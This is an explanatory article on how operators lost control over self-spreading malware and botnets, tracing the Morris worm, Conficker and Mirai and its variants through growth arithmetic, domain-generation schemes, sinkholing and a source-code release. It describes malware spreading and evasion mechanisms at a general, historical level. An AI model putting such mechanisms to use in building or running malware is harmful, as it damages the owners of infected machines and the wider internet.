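# Loss of control over self-propagating criminal malware and botnets

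## What worms and botnets are, and four kinds of control over them

Malware is software that someone runs on other people's computers without their permission, usually to make money or do damage. Most malware stays where its user puts it, but some copies itself from machine to machine, or runs on many thousands of machines that its operators can command remotely. Malware of these kinds has sometimes spread further than its operators intended, done damage they did not intend, passed to other people against their wishes, or kept running after they had stopped using it. The first widely known case dates from 1988. Such cases are also relevant to the newer question of what may happen when criminals run AI agents (language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line) with no technical barriers around them.

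### Terms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help at each step. *The Internet Worm Incident*, Spafford's Purdue University report on the 1988 outbreak, contrasts worms with viruses, which add themselves to other programs and run only when those programs run. Viruses tend to spread more slowly because they need some action by a user, according to *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). That taxonomy also separates a worm's spreading routines from its payload, the code that does what the author wants done on each machine, such as deleting files or sending spam. A bug in the spreading routines usually keeps a worm from spreading, but a worm with a broken payload, or none, can still spread and do harm through the traffic and computing load it creates.

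A botnet is a group of infected devices that take orders from whoever controls them. Many botnets grow through a worm, though criminals also assemble them in other ways. The operator of a worm or botnet is the person or group running it, who may not have written it. Mirai, a botnet made up mostly of small internet-connected devices, peaked at 600,000 infections, according to *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017). Its operators used it to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic.

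Infected devices receive their orders from a command server. In the simplest arrangement, every device periodically contacts one such server and carries out the instructions it finds there, so anyone who takes over the server's internet address also takes over communication with the devices. Defenders use this to set up a sinkhole, a server of their own that receives the connections meant for the command server, typically because they have acquired the domain name the devices use to find it. They can then count the infected devices, and the operator can no longer reach those devices by that route, but the malware stays on all of them.

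A variant is a changed version of existing malware, often run by someone other than the original author. Making one can take little work. Weaver and colleagues report that an attacker made the Slapper worm by inserting a new method of entry into the source code of an older worm, Scalper.

### Four kinds of control

Dividing control over malware into four abilities is useful because an operator can lose some of them while keeping others.

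Control of spread is the ability to decide how fast and how far the code copies itself. Slammer, a 2003 worm, sent out copies as fast as each infected machine's connection allowed, so it spread far faster than earlier worms. Weaver and colleagues describe this speed as an inadvertent side effect of fitting the whole worm into a single packet of data.

Control of effect is the ability to decide what the code does to the machines and networks it reaches. The email worm SirCam attached random files from each victim's computer to the messages it sent, which leaked private documents to strangers. The taxonomy also classifies this as an accident.

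Exclusive control means being the only one who can run, change or command the code and its infected machines. Code Red II, a worm of 2001, opened a back door on each machine that let anyone with a web browser run commands there. Some people used it to switch off the vulnerable web server and restart the machine, which was probably not what the author intended. Copies of another worm, Hybris, looked online for new modules but verified them cryptographically before running them, so a stranger could not simply supply one.

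Control of stopping is the ability to end the spread and remove or disable the copies. The clearest early example comes from legitimate research. In *The "Worm" Programs*, Shoch and Hupp (1982) describe worms they built at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto to do useful computation on idle office machines, with their users' consent. One night they left a small worm running on a few computers, and in the morning they found dozens of machines crashed. Whenever someone restarted a machine, the worm loaded itself and crashed it again, and some of the computers were behind locked doors. Shoch and Hupp guessed that a copy of the program had been corrupted while moving between machines, so that new copies failed on starting and the surviving ones kept trying to replace them.

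However, Shoch and Hupp had built in a way to stop the worm. A separate program sent a stop command over the network to every running copy. All of them stopped, but about 100 dead machines were left around the building. They had lost control of spread and of effect but kept control of stopping. They later added a "worm watcher", a separate program that monitored the network and could shrink or shut down any worm that grew past a set limit.

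A criminal could also build in a kill switch, meaning any condition or command that makes malware stop, but would face a risk that the Xerox researchers did not. Anyone who finds the switch can use it, and defenders have the most reason to look for it. Protecting the switch with cryptography helps, as in Hybris, but not if the operator can no longer get a message through to the copies.

### Intended, foreseen and unforeseen harm

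Harm from an attack is plainly a loss of control only if the operator did not foresee it. A large or indiscriminate attack is not by itself evidence of lost control, because the operator may have wanted the harm or foreseen and accepted it. For example, someone who uses a botnet to flood one company's website may know that the traffic will slow other sites on the same network and go ahead anyway. Such indifference can do as much damage as an accident, but the operator still gets roughly the outcome he chose.

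A code release, the publication of malware's source code, needs the same care. The authors lose exclusive control against their will if thieves or rivals leak the code, but they give it up by choice if they publish the code themselves, sometimes for good reasons of their own. The variants that strangers then build are a consequence of that choice.

Real cases are hard to sort this way because outsiders see the damage but have to infer what the operator intended. A defendant has every reason to call the damage an accident. The code is better evidence, for example if it contains a limit that the author wrote but that failed, and so is what the operator did on noticing the result. Carelessness makes sorting harder still, because an operator may fail to foresee something that any competent person would have foreseen. Whether he should have known better is relevant to blame, but control depends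 on what he actually expected.

### How a worm grows

Errors in a worm are hard to correct mainly because of the arithmetic of its growth. Suppose that a fixed number of vulnerable machines exists, that each infected machine picks its targets at random, and that at the start each one finds K new victims an hour. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines already infected. Each attack then has a chance of 1 − a of landing on a machine that is still clean, and the infected share grows at the rate

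da/dt = K · a · (1 − a).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes simple epidemics. While a is small, the term in brackets is close to 1 and growth is exponential, with a doubling time of about 0.69/K hours. As a approaches 1, nearly every attack hits a machine that already has the worm, so growth levels off.

Suppose a worm's infections double every 75 minutes, which corresponds to a K of about 0.55. This rate is realistic, since Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that Mirai doubled every 76 minutes in its early hours. One infection becomes 1,024 after ten doublings, which take twelve and a half hours, and 1,048,576 after twenty, which take 25 hours. An author who releases the worm at 6 p.m. and notices an error the next day is too late, because the worm has infected about a thousand machines by 6:30 a.m., which might seem manageable, and about a million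 by 7 p.m.

Late repairs also delay the worm only briefly. If defenders or a repentant author clean half of all infected machines while growth is still exponential, the worm makes up the loss in 75 minutes, its doubling time. Small errors in estimating its speed also lead to very large errors in estimating its size. An author who believed the doubling time was 150 minutes would expect 1,024 infections after 25 hours, about a thousand times too few.

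The figure of one million assumes that vulnerable machines are plentiful. With ten million of them, the full equation gives about 950,000 infections after 25 hours, close to the simple doubling rule. With only 300,000, it gives about 233,000, more than three quarters of the total, and the worm is running out of targets. Something like this happened to the first Code Red worm in 2001. Weaver and colleagues estimate that it infected about 360,000 machines in roughly 12 hours. Some ten million machines ran the web server software it attacked, but those 360,000 may have been nearly all the ones that were both vulnerable and reachable from the public internet. The supply of such machines limits the damage, but the worm's author does not control that limit.

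The equation counts machines, on the assumption that a second copy arriving at an infected machine changes nothing, which was not true of the 1988 worm.

### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell University, released a worm onto the internet on 2 November 1988. The internet then linked about 60,000 computers, most of them at universities, research centres and military sites. He started the worm from a machine at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to hide its origin. According to the fullest account of his aims, the federal appeals court ruling in *United States v. Morris* (Second Circuit, 1991), he wanted to demonstrate how poor the security of computer networks was. He meant the worm to spread widely without attracting attention and to use too little computing time to disrupt anyone's work. It got into computers through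 flaws in two common programs, by guessing passwords, and through arrangements that let users of one computer access another without a password.

Morris foresaw that many copies on one computer would slow it down, reveal the worm and eventually crash the machine. He therefore had each arriving copy check whether the computer already held one, and install itself only if it did not. But defenders could then easily keep the worm out by programming their computers to report a copy falsely. To get round that, he made the worm install itself one time in seven even when a computer reported a copy. He also expected ordinary restarts, which most machines went through every week or two, to clear away accumulated copies.

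The program as written differed slightly from the court's description. *A Tour of the Worm*, Seeley's University of Utah analysis based on the reconstructed source code, found that a new copy looked for one already running, and the two then in effect tossed a coin to decide which would shut down. One new copy in seven, chosen at random, skipped this procedure. Spafford calls these copies "immortal" because no later coin toss could remove them, and thinks they were probably the main cause of the overload.

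The arithmetic is the same on either account. If 70 more copies arrive at a machine that already has the worm, about 60 go through the check, which is meant to keep the total unchanged, and the other ten or so keep running. Seventy is a realistic number. A computer in the University of Chicago's physics department logged more than 225 infection attempts in one night, all from machines at Cornell. If every attempt had delivered a copy, the one-in-seven rule alone would have left about 32 running. Morris had chosen a fraction that looked small, but he underestimated how many copies it would apply to.

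Other faults made things worse. A copy that lost the coin toss did not quit until it had worked through a good part of its password guessing. New copies started without their parent's record of which machines already had the worm, so they attacked those machines again. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, an analysis from MIT, also found timing errors. If several copies arrived within a few seconds of each other, or if the machine was slow to respond, the check could fail and the copies would keep running. These extra copies slowed the machine further, which made the check fail more often.

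Seeley's log of the main computer science machine at Utah shows how quickly this happened. Load is usually measured as the average number of jobs waiting to run. On that machine it was between 0.5 and 2 on a normal evening, and response slowed drastically above 20. The load was 5 thirty-two minutes after infection and 16 after 72 minutes. Five minutes later the machine had reached its limit of 100 active processes, and nobody could use it. An administrator killed all the copies of the worm, but new copies arrived and pushed the load to 27 within about twenty minutes, and he shut the computer down.

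Doug McIlroy, a computer scientist who was a character witness at Morris's trial, argued in *Having been stupid, to deleterious effect of others, I can't find it* (2017), a mailing-list thread, that testing the worm on an isolated network first would have "proved" it safe, because everything would have gone quiet once every machine had it. He wrote, only half joking, that Morris's real fault was a "lack of appreciation of exponentials". This seems right, because a handful of machines can send each other only so many copies, and the trouble came from the number of infected machines sending copies to the same place. A test would still have revealed some of the timing errors.

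Nobody knows how many computers the worm reached. Newspapers reported about 6,000. GAO (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, traced that number to an estimate that 10 percent of MIT's machines had the worm. Someone had applied that percentage to the whole internet, although other sites did not have the same share of vulnerable machines. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated 1,000 to 3,000. Spafford's estimate of less than 5 percent of the network also comes to under 3,000, and these lower figures look more credible. The worm destroyed no files, but it used up computing time and staff spent hours on repairs. The Second Circuit put the cost at between $200 and more than $53,000 for each installation.

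On the night of the release, Morris saw that the worm was multiplying much faster than he had expected, and he telephoned Andy Sudduth, a friend at Harvard. At 3:34 a.m. Eastern time, Sudduth posted an anonymous warning to a mailing list with brief instructions for stopping the worm. Hardly anyone saw it in time. The message was stuck for almost two days at a gateway computer, which its administrator had shut down to slow the worm, according to eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001). Many other sites had cut off their mail for the same reason. Eichin and Rochlis considered this a serious mistake, because the worm could get in by other routes and people were sending the repairs by mail.

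Morris had no other means of stopping the worm because, as Spafford notes, its code contained no mechanism to halt the spread. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT, Purdue and elsewhere took the worm apart and distributed fixes. Most sites were clear of it after two days, though infection attempts by stray copies continued until early December. Eichin and Rochlis call the failure of the reinfection check critical to the worm's own "failure", because the resulting overload drew attention to it; without the overload, the worm might have lasted much longer. They and their colleagues at Berkeley kept the reconstructed source code to themselves because they feared that someone would release a destructive variant before enough sites had repaired the flaws.

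Morris wanted the worm to spread widely, and he knowingly accepted some duplicate copies to make it hard to kill. But he had written a check to prevent the overload and tried to raise the alarm within hours, which is strong evidence that he did not expect it. A Cornell commission came to much the same view, according to the university newspaper's account, which Comer (1989) passed on to an online newsgroup in *A Nice Summary of the Cornell Report*. The commission found no evidence that Morris intended uncontrolled replication. It also found that he had shown "reckless disregard" of the probable consequences and had made only minimal efforts to halt the worm, telling nobody in a position of responsibility. Spafford, writing before the trial, thought the worm's author might have meant to clog the network all along, but the failed check and the warning make that hard to believe. Morris lost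 control over the worm's spread and effects within hours, and he never really had control over stopping it.

A jury convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. The sentence was three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, plus the costs of his supervision. On appeal he argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause a loss, but the Second Circuit rejected the argument in March 1991. The court read the statute as requiring proof that he meant to enter the computers without authorization, but not that he meant to stop anyone from using them.

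## Conficker: a botnet too closely watched to use

Conficker, a Windows worm that appeared twenty years after the Morris worm, limited its use of computing power and bandwidth. It did not overload the machines it infected, so their owners had little reason to notice it. Within a few months its operators had a botnet of several million machines. They used part of it to distribute spam software and fake security software for a few weeks in spring 2009, then apparently abandoned it. A common explanation is that the botnet had grown so large that too many people were watching it.

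### Spread and size

Conficker infected Windows computers through a flaw that Microsoft had patched on 23 October 2008, four weeks before the worm appeared, but many owners had not installed the patch. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it in January 2009, according to the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security based on interviews with 15 people who fought the worm. For most of 20 November, SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, saw about 3,000 infected computers an hour probing its monitoring network, hardly more than normal for older malware. The number began to rise at 6 p.m. and reached 115,000 an hour by 9 a.m. the next day. By late December, SRI put the total at 1 to 1.5 million infected machines.

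On 29 December the operators released a second version, B. It also spread by guessing weak passwords on shared folders and by copying itself onto USB sticks, which carried it to computers it could not otherwise reach. The sticks often reinfected machines that people had just cleaned. Conficker infected computers in the British, French and German militaries.

Nobody knows how large the botnet became. Scientific American's *What Conficker Reveals about Internet Crime*, published in June 2009, gives 10 million machines. The security firm F-Secure estimated a peak of 15 million, which others thought too high. The Rendon Group gives 5 to 13 million for a year after the release.

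The figures differ so much because researchers had to count the internet addresses from which infected machines contacted sinkholes, rather than the machines themselves, and one machine can use many addresses. Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten analysed more than five years of sinkhole records in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (2015) and found 223 million different addresses in 2009 alone. In Germany a subscriber's address typically changes every 24 hours, so one infected computer there could appear as seven in a week, while a Dutch subscriber may keep the same address for months. Counting addresses can also underestimate infections, because several computers can share one address.

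### Generated addresses and the effort to block them

Conficker's operators had the worm calculate new addresses every day so that it did not depend on a single one that defenders could take over. Each copy used the date to generate the same list of 250 domain names, then tried to contact them. The operators could work out the list in advance, register any one of the names and leave new instructions there. They also protected the instructions cryptographically so that a stranger who registered a name could not take over the botnet.

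Researchers extracted the formula from the code fairly easily and could then calculate the lists too. But they had to hold all 250 names every day, because the operators needed only one. An earlier attempt against Srizbi, a large spam botnet, had shown how hard this was to keep up. The security firm FireEye and its partners registered Srizbi's names in late 2008 and kept the operators out for about two weeks. Then FireEye ran short of money, and the operators regained control.

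In January 2009 a few researchers were registering Conficker's domain names by hand and paying for them. Microsoft then asked for help from Neustar, which manages .biz names. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's naming system, agreed to waive its fees. The resulting alliance, the Conficker Working Group, went public on 12 February, and Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's makers. By that day the group had registered every name on the worm's lists for the next ten days, and it pointed them at sinkholes.

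Four days later researchers found a new version, B++, that could receive updates without contacting a generated domain. Version C, a major rewrite, followed within weeks. From 1 April it would generate 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, most of them national, such as .in for India. Infected machines could now also pass updates directly to each other. ICANN and the Working Group had less than three weeks to persuade more than 100 national registries to block the names, and the vast majority cooperated.

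The longer list also made it harder for the operators to reach their own machines. Each machine tried only 500 of the 50,000 names, so it had a 1 in 100 chance of trying any given one. If machines chose at random, operators who held n names on a given day would reach a share of 1 − 0.99ⁿ of them, which is 1 percent for one name and half for 69. The direct connections made up for this by letting a few updated machines pass the update on to the rest. Some members of the Working Group thought that the 50,000 names were a decoy meant to exhaust the group and that the direct connections were the real danger.

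Despite the blocking, some machines moved to version C on 5 March, and more followed on 10 and 17 March, when the group mistakenly failed to register a domain name. Nearly a million computers ended up with version C, but most of the botnet remained on the older versions.

The formula also produced domain names that other people already owned. One of the names for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and traffic from millions of infected machines could have slowed or shut down its website. The airline redirected the address to a sinkhole in time. Such a disruption would have been a small loss of control over the malware's effects, since nothing suggests that the operators were targeting an airline.

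### What the operators earned and who went to prison

Version A made every infected machine try to download a file from TrafficConverter.biz, the site of a business that paid hackers to distribute scareware, fake security software that frightens people into paying for it. The site received more than 83 million requests from at least 179,000 addresses in 12 hours on 24 November 2008, according to a June 2011 article on KrebsOnSecurity, a computer crime news site. All of the requests seem to have been for a page that did not exist. Joe Stewart, a researcher who examined the site's logs, thought so many simultaneous downloads would probably have crashed the site if the file had been there. The operators may have tried and failed to earn commissions, but KrebsOnSecurity also suggests that they or a competitor may have wanted to ruin the business.

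They were more successful in April 2009. They used the direct connections to send a new version, E, to machines that already had version C. It installed a spam program called Waledac and a scareware product that displayed constant warnings and offered to clean the computer for $50. On 3 May version E deleted itself and left version C in place. Other people had written Waledac, which suggests that Conficker's operators were renting out the infected machines, but the Rendon Group could not establish whether the operators made a profit.

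In June 2011 Ukraine's security service seized computers and cash from a group that it accused of using Conficker to spread scareware. An FBI spokeswoman was more cautious, telling KrebsOnSecurity only that there were indications that a Conficker variant was "one of the delivery mechanisms" in the case. American courts later sentenced two men who had processed card payments for the scareware ring, though the U.S. Department of Justice's announcements of the sentences do not mention Conficker. Mikael Patrick Sallnert, a Swede, received 48 months in 2012, according to the department's *Payment Processor for Scareware Cybercrime Ring Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison*. Alexander Mihailovski, from Belarus, received four years, according to its *Belarus Native Involved in Credit Card Processing ‘Scareware’ Scheme Sentenced* (2017).

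Conficker's share of the $71 million that the ring took from about 960,000 people is unknown and may have been small. The ring also tricked people with web pages showing fake scans, and Sallnert's payment system was running by about August 2008, three months before the worm existed. Asghari and colleagues write that nearly a million people bought the fake antivirus program that the worm installed, but their number matches the total for the whole ring.

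Nobody had publicly identified Conficker's authors when the Rendon Group finished its study. More than seven years after the outbreak, the security writer Graham Cluley wrote in *Seven years on, the Conficker worm is not dead… but dominating* that, as far as he knew, they were still at large and Microsoft had never paid the reward.

### Was it too hot to use?

The best-known explanation for the operators' retreat comes from the journalist Mark Bowden, who wrote a book about the worm in 2011 and a New York Times article about it in 2019. *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) summarizes the article's argument that Ukrainian criminals had built a platform for theft that was more successful than they expected or even wanted, and that it became "too hot to use" as its growth alarmed security experts worldwide. Bowden's main source was a 2015 article in a US government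 journal available only to readers with security clearances, so outsiders cannot easily check the evidence. The security researcher David Harley had already made much the same argument in a 2013 article on We Live Security, the blog of the antivirus company ESET, adding that the operators never made any substantial money.

Some of the evidence fits the explanation that the botnet was too closely watched to use. After releasing version E, their last known act, the operators apparently sent no orders, even to machines they could still reach. They also followed security research closely. Version B, for example, used a cryptographic method published only about ten weeks earlier. They must have known how many people were working against them.

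But for months the attention did not deter Conficker's operators. They gave version B extra ways of spreading when they probably had a million machines already, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the worm grew more than they wanted. They released version C after Microsoft had offered a reward for information leading to their arrest. Newspapers and television had presented 1 April, when version C would start using its longer list of domain names, as a possible catastrophe, and the operators sent out the scareware a week later. If fear ended the campaign, it did so only after the publicity had peaked.

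Successful blocking explains why the operators did not use most of the botnet. Machines with versions A and B depended mainly on the generated addresses for new orders, and the Working Group held those addresses, so the operators could not have used these machines whatever risks they were willing to take. But blocking does not explain why they neglected the machines with version C, which could pass orders among themselves. Researchers saw more than a million IP addresses with that version in April 2009 and still saw 300,000 to 400,000 in December. Even the lower figure is half of Mirai's peak. Some of the Rendon Group's interviewees also thought that a determined author would have found a gap in the blocking, and according to the group's study, Conficker's author did not seem to have tried very hard.

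A plan to rent out the botnet would explain its open-ended design and the installation that removed itself after a month, but not why the renting stopped. Customers may not have wanted machines that hundreds of researchers were watching, or the operators may have decided that the money was not worth the risk. In either case, Bowden would be partly right. The police raids came two years too late to have ended the renting. There is little evidence for other theories, such as that a government wrote the worm or that it was a decoy to draw attention from more profitable malware.

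Attention and blocking probably worked together, since the worm's size led defenders to form the Working Group. Blocking 250 domain names a day takes the same work whether a botnet has ten thousand machines or ten million, so defenders have much more reason to do it for a very large one. For Conficker, competing companies shared data, ICANN waived fees and registries around the world gave their time. A botnet can therefore become too large to use even if its operators don't fear arrest. This doesn't always happen, since Srizbi was also among the largest botnets of its kind and nobody paid to keep it blocked. Being conspicuous can also matter more than being large. We Live Security describes Flashback, malware that infected Apple computers in 2012 and may have earned up to $10,000 a day. Defenders responded quickly, partly because outbreaks on those computers were rare, and soon wiped it out.

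### The infections that remained

The worm went on spreading without its operators. In May 2009 the security firm Symantec estimated that it was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some of them for a second time. Asghari and colleagues found that infections in most countries peaked around the end of 2010, about 20 months after the operators' last known act. The number then fell by 37 percent a year in the median country, halving about every 18 months. National campaigns to clean up infected computers had no visible effect on the rate of decline, and nearly a million machines still had the worm when the study appeared in 2015.

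Bekker reports one of the latest estimates, up to 500,000 infected machines in 2019. At 37 percent a year, a million would have shrunk to about 160,000 in four years, so cleanup may have slowed once most of the remaining machines were unmaintained. The million and the 500,000 may also have been counted differently. About a year later, the security firm Bitdefender was still registering up to 150,000 detections a month, according to *After 12 Years, Malware’s puzzling Nuisance Worm Conficker Refuses To Die*, though one machine can cause many detections.

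The operators knew how to make the worm remove itself, as version E did on schedule, but they gave no end date to the versions that did most of the spreading. Once the Working Group held the generated addresses, the operators also had no dependable way to tell those copies to stop. Infected machines now connected to the Working Group, but it could not simply send a stop command itself, because the worm accepted only instructions that carried the operators' cryptographic signature. This protection worked well enough that nobody took over the botnet, but it meant that the owners of the infected machines had to remove the worm themselves.

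## Mirai: the 2016 code release and the variants that followed

Unlike Conficker's operators, Mirai's creators gave up exclusive control by choice. They started their botnet in August 2016 and published its source code two months later. Within weeks, other people were using the code to build their own botnets. Two of them caused much larger outages than they seem to have wanted. One made Twitter, Netflix and other large websites unreachable for much of a day. The other knocked about 900,000 German customers offline while trying to add their routers to his botnet.

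### How the original botnet worked

Mirai ran mainly on security cameras, video recorders and home routers, which few owners think of as computers. Many still had the user name and password set at the factory. Antonakakis and colleagues worked out from the published source code how the malware exploited this.

Each infected device sent short probes to random internet addresses to find other devices that accepted remote logins. When one answered, the malware tried ten combinations of user name and password, chosen at random from a list of 62. A device whose factory password was on the list therefore had about a one in six chance of letting the malware in each time. If a combination worked, the infected device sent the address and password to the operators' report server rather than copying itself to the new device. A separate program, the loader, then logged in, determined what kind of device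 it was and installed a suitable version of the malware. The new device began probing too, while it waited for the command server to send it a target to flood with traffic.

This arrangement gave Mirai's authors more control than most worms allow. New infections depended on their report server and loader, so they could stop the spread by turning either one off. The code also barred infected devices from probing about 340 million addresses, including blocks belonging to the US Department of Defense. These made up about 8 percent of the addresses Mirai could otherwise have tried. The authors chose the target and length of every attack through the command server.

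Other features made the botnet harder to maintain. Unlike Conficker, Mirai did not survive a restart, so a botnet whose operators stopped loading the malware onto devices would have shrunk as people restarted their cameras and routers. A restarted device usually still had its factory password, and whoever found it first could infect it. Operators therefore had to keep probing for devices to keep their botnet the same size.

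Mirai also shut down competing malware on the devices it infected and closed the remote-login service through which it had entered. Its developers added much of this behavior in September 2016, and the researchers found the most aggressive version in a sample from the day before the code release. While only one group had the code, these features protected its infected devices from other groups. After the release, every variant inherited them and used them against the other variants.

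### How far it spread

Antonakakis and colleagues used several sources of data to follow Mirai for seven months. They relied mainly on a network telescope, a block of 4.7 million addresses on which they recorded all incoming traffic. About one in every 840 of Mirai's random probes would have landed there. The probes were easy to recognize because of a shortcut in the code. Each contained a number that ordinary software picks at random, but Mirai always set it to the target's address. The researchers found this match in 116.2 billion of the 370 billion packets they recorded, when they would have expected about 86 matches by chance alone.

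Those probes came from 55.4 million addresses, roughly 90 times the number of devices in Mirai at its peak. As with Conficker, many devices changed addresses repeatedly. The researchers therefore estimated the botnet's size by counting only the devices probing at the start of each hour. They also collected malware with decoy devices, used scans of the whole internet to identify the makes of infected devices, and studied records of domain-name lookups. The internet company Akamai ran a program that posed as an infected device and recorded the orders it received from 484 command servers.

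Mirai began to spread on 1 August 2016, about 40 minutes after a single computer at a hosting company finished a two-hour scan. Within a minute, 834 devices were probing for others. There were 11,000 within ten minutes and nearly 65,000 after 20 hours. Growth was not steady at the often-quoted rate of one doubling every 76 minutes, which would have taken the botnet from 11,000 devices to 65,000 in little more than three hours. Mirai's creators probably started with a stock of devices found in the first scan, after which the botnet grew more slowly on average. The researchers suggest that growth may have been slower because the loader, which ran on the creators' own servers, could not keep up.

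In September 2016 the botnet stayed at 200,000 to 300,000 devices, 41.5 percent of them in Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam. Most scanned slowly, sending probes at less than 250 bytes a second, while a computer infected with Slammer sent about 6,000 times as much. The botnet peaked at 600,000 devices at the end of November, after one of the variants gained a new way to infect routers. By late February 2017 only about 100,000 infected devices remained. Much of the decline was in a few networks, and the number at Telefónica Colombia fell by 98.5 percent, which suggests that some internet providers had taken action.

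### Why the authors gave the code away

Three young Americans, Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman, ran the original botnet. CyberTalk (2017) quotes a plea agreement in which White admitted that they had built it to attack business competitors and people they held grudges against. They also planned to rent it out and to extort money from hosting companies. Much of this business involved the computer game Minecraft, whose players and server owners often paid for attacks on each other.

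In September 2016, Mirai's creators attacked OVH, a large hosting company, apparently to reach Minecraft servers on its network. They then attacked KrebsOnSecurity, a site run by Brian Krebs, a journalist who specialized in identifying people like them. This attack peaked on 21 September at 623 gigabits per second, 35 times the average of the 269 attacks on the site since 2012. Akamai stopped protecting the site, which was offline for almost four days. Both attacks appear to have done what Mirai's creators wanted.

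On 30 September 2016, someone using the name Anna-senpai published Mirai's source code on Hack Forums, a site popular with amateur hackers (Hackett, 2016, *Why a Hacker Dumped Code Behind Colossal Website-Trampling Botnet*). In the accompanying post, he announced his retirement, writing that he had made his money and that many people were now looking at the kind of insecure devices Mirai infected. Imperva's *Breaking Down Mirai* describes another possible explanation, that he was trying to hide his tracks. While only Mirai's creators had the source code, finding it on someone's computer would have been strong evidence against him. Once the code was public, having a copy proved little, and attacks by strangers would confuse investigators.

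Both explanations could be true, since a man who thinks investigators are closing in has good reason to retire and to make the evidence worthless. If Anna-senpai hoped to stay anonymous, he failed. KrebsOnSecurity (2017) identified him as Jha in January, after a four-month investigation. TechTarget's *Mirai creators and operators plead guilty to federal charges* reports that all three men pleaded guilty in December 2017 to conspiracy to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by operating Mirai. A jury had convicted Morris under the same law. The US Department of Justice announced that the guilty pleas covered two botnets, and Jha also admitted attacking the computer network of Rutgers University, where he had studied.

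Mirai's creators chose to give up exclusive control, as the Shai-Hulud worm's creators did in 2026, and they could not take it back. Other criminals kept their botnets small to avoid the danger of publicity. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) describes a complaint in which US prosecutors allege that the operators of Rapper Bot, a later botnet, kept it at a size that was powerful but "manageable to control". It had about 65,000 devices when police arrested one of its operators.

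### Many botnets competing for the same devices

By the end of February 2017, Antonakakis and colleagues had collected 1,028 samples of Mirai. These contained 48 different password lists, with 371 passwords in all, and the domain names of 67 command servers. The researchers traced which domain names had shared internet addresses and found 33 clusters with no infrastructure in common. Akamai's imitation device received 64,000 attack commands. After merging duplicates, the researchers counted 15,194 attacks on 5,046 targets.

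The number of groups behind these botnets is uncertain. When the researchers grouped the command servers by the orders they had sent, they got 93 clusters instead of 33. Cloudflare argues in its account of the study that there were fewer groups than clusters of infrastructure, because several clusters attacked the same Minecraft servers.

Newcomers did not need much skill to run a large Mirai botnet. Researchers compared the variants by counting how often customers of one large US internet provider looked up their command servers, which gives a rough idea of relative size. The largest variant reached 61,440 lookups in a day, compared with a peak of 58,335 for the original botnet, yet showed no sign that its operators had improved the malware over time. Another variant, whose operators kept adding passwords for the malware to try, ranked 19th of 33.

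The release greatly increased the number of operators, but it does not seem to have added many infected devices at first. The original botnet had already leveled off in September, presumably because it had found most of the devices that its passwords could open. The researchers describe no jump in the total during October, but two newer botnets overtook the original in the middle of that month. By then, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2016), dozens of new botnets were competing for a finite pool of devices.

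Restarts kept this competition going. Because Mirai blocked further logins to the devices it infected, a rival usually had to wait until a device restarted and accepted its factory password again. The device then went to whichever botnet reached it first. If all infected devices probe at the same rate and try the same passwords, a botnet with a third of the devices sends a third of the probes and should capture about a third of the devices that restart. It tends to keep its share while it keeps probing, but if its loader fails for a day, its rivals can take every device that restarts in the meantime. The surest way to grow was to find a way into devices that no other botnet could reach.

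Operators also attacked each other directly. Mirai botnets attacked 47 of the 484 command servers that Akamai monitored. The researchers grouped the servers by the orders they sent, and 26 of the 93 groups had been targets at least once.

Allison Nixon, a researcher at the security firm Flashpoint, told KrebsOnSecurity that many customers rented the same botnet without knowing each other. Long attacks could crash the malware or the device, so customers who each wanted as much traffic as possible could make the botnet lose devices faster than it gained them. She thought one group had responded by dividing its devices among several command servers and rationing the traffic. This also made the botnet harder to shut down.

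Variants continued to appear after the study ended. In November 2017 the security firm Check Point detected Satori, which entered Huawei routers through a software flaw. US prosecutors accused a man of running Satori. The Daily Beast called him a newbie and reported that he had joined Hack Forums only in 2015. Aisuru and Kimwolf, two descendants of Mirai, were among the largest botnets of 2025 and 2026.

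### The attack on Dyn

On 21 October 2016, three weeks after the code release, someone used the largest Mirai variant to attack Dyn, a company that translated website names into internet addresses for its customers. Antonakakis and colleagues recorded 23 attack commands against Dyn between 11:07 and 16:55 UTC. Most of the first 21 started bursts of about 25 seconds, and the last two started attacks of one hour and five hours. Many people could not open Amazon, GitHub, Netflix, PayPal, Reddit or Twitter, although those companies' own servers were still running.

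Mirai's original authors were probably not responsible for the attack. According to a journalist's report summarized by CyberTalk, other hackers were believed to have launched it. The variant also shared no infrastructure with the original botnet. Only 71 percent of a sample of about 107,000 attacking addresses matched known Mirai devices, so machines outside the botnet may also have taken part.

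The attacker's other targets that day included PlayStation, Xbox Live and a company that hosted game servers, and PlayStation used all the Dyn addresses under attack. Antonakakis and colleagues concluded that the attacker was probably aiming at gaming services and disrupted Dyn's other customers incidentally. A guilty plea in a US federal court in December 2020 supports this. The defendant, who had been a minor in 2016, admitted taking part, and prosecutors said the aim was to take the PlayStation Network offline.

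The attackers may well not have foreseen at first how many other websites would go down. But at 22:17 UTC, when the outage had been in the news for most of the day, someone ordered the botnet to attack Dyn and PlayStation again, this time for ten hours. Whoever gave that order must have known that attacking Dyn also took down other websites, and accepted that damage.

### Daniel Kaye and the attacks on Liberia

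The aims of Daniel Kaye, who operated another large variant, are much better documented. Kaye, a freelance hacker with British and Israeli citizenship, worked for Avishai Marziano, the chief executive of the Liberian phone company Cellcom, who wanted to harm its larger competitor, Lonestar. The fullest account is *The hacker who took down a country*, a syndicated Bloomberg feature in The Business Standard based on court filings and interviews with Kaye and others.

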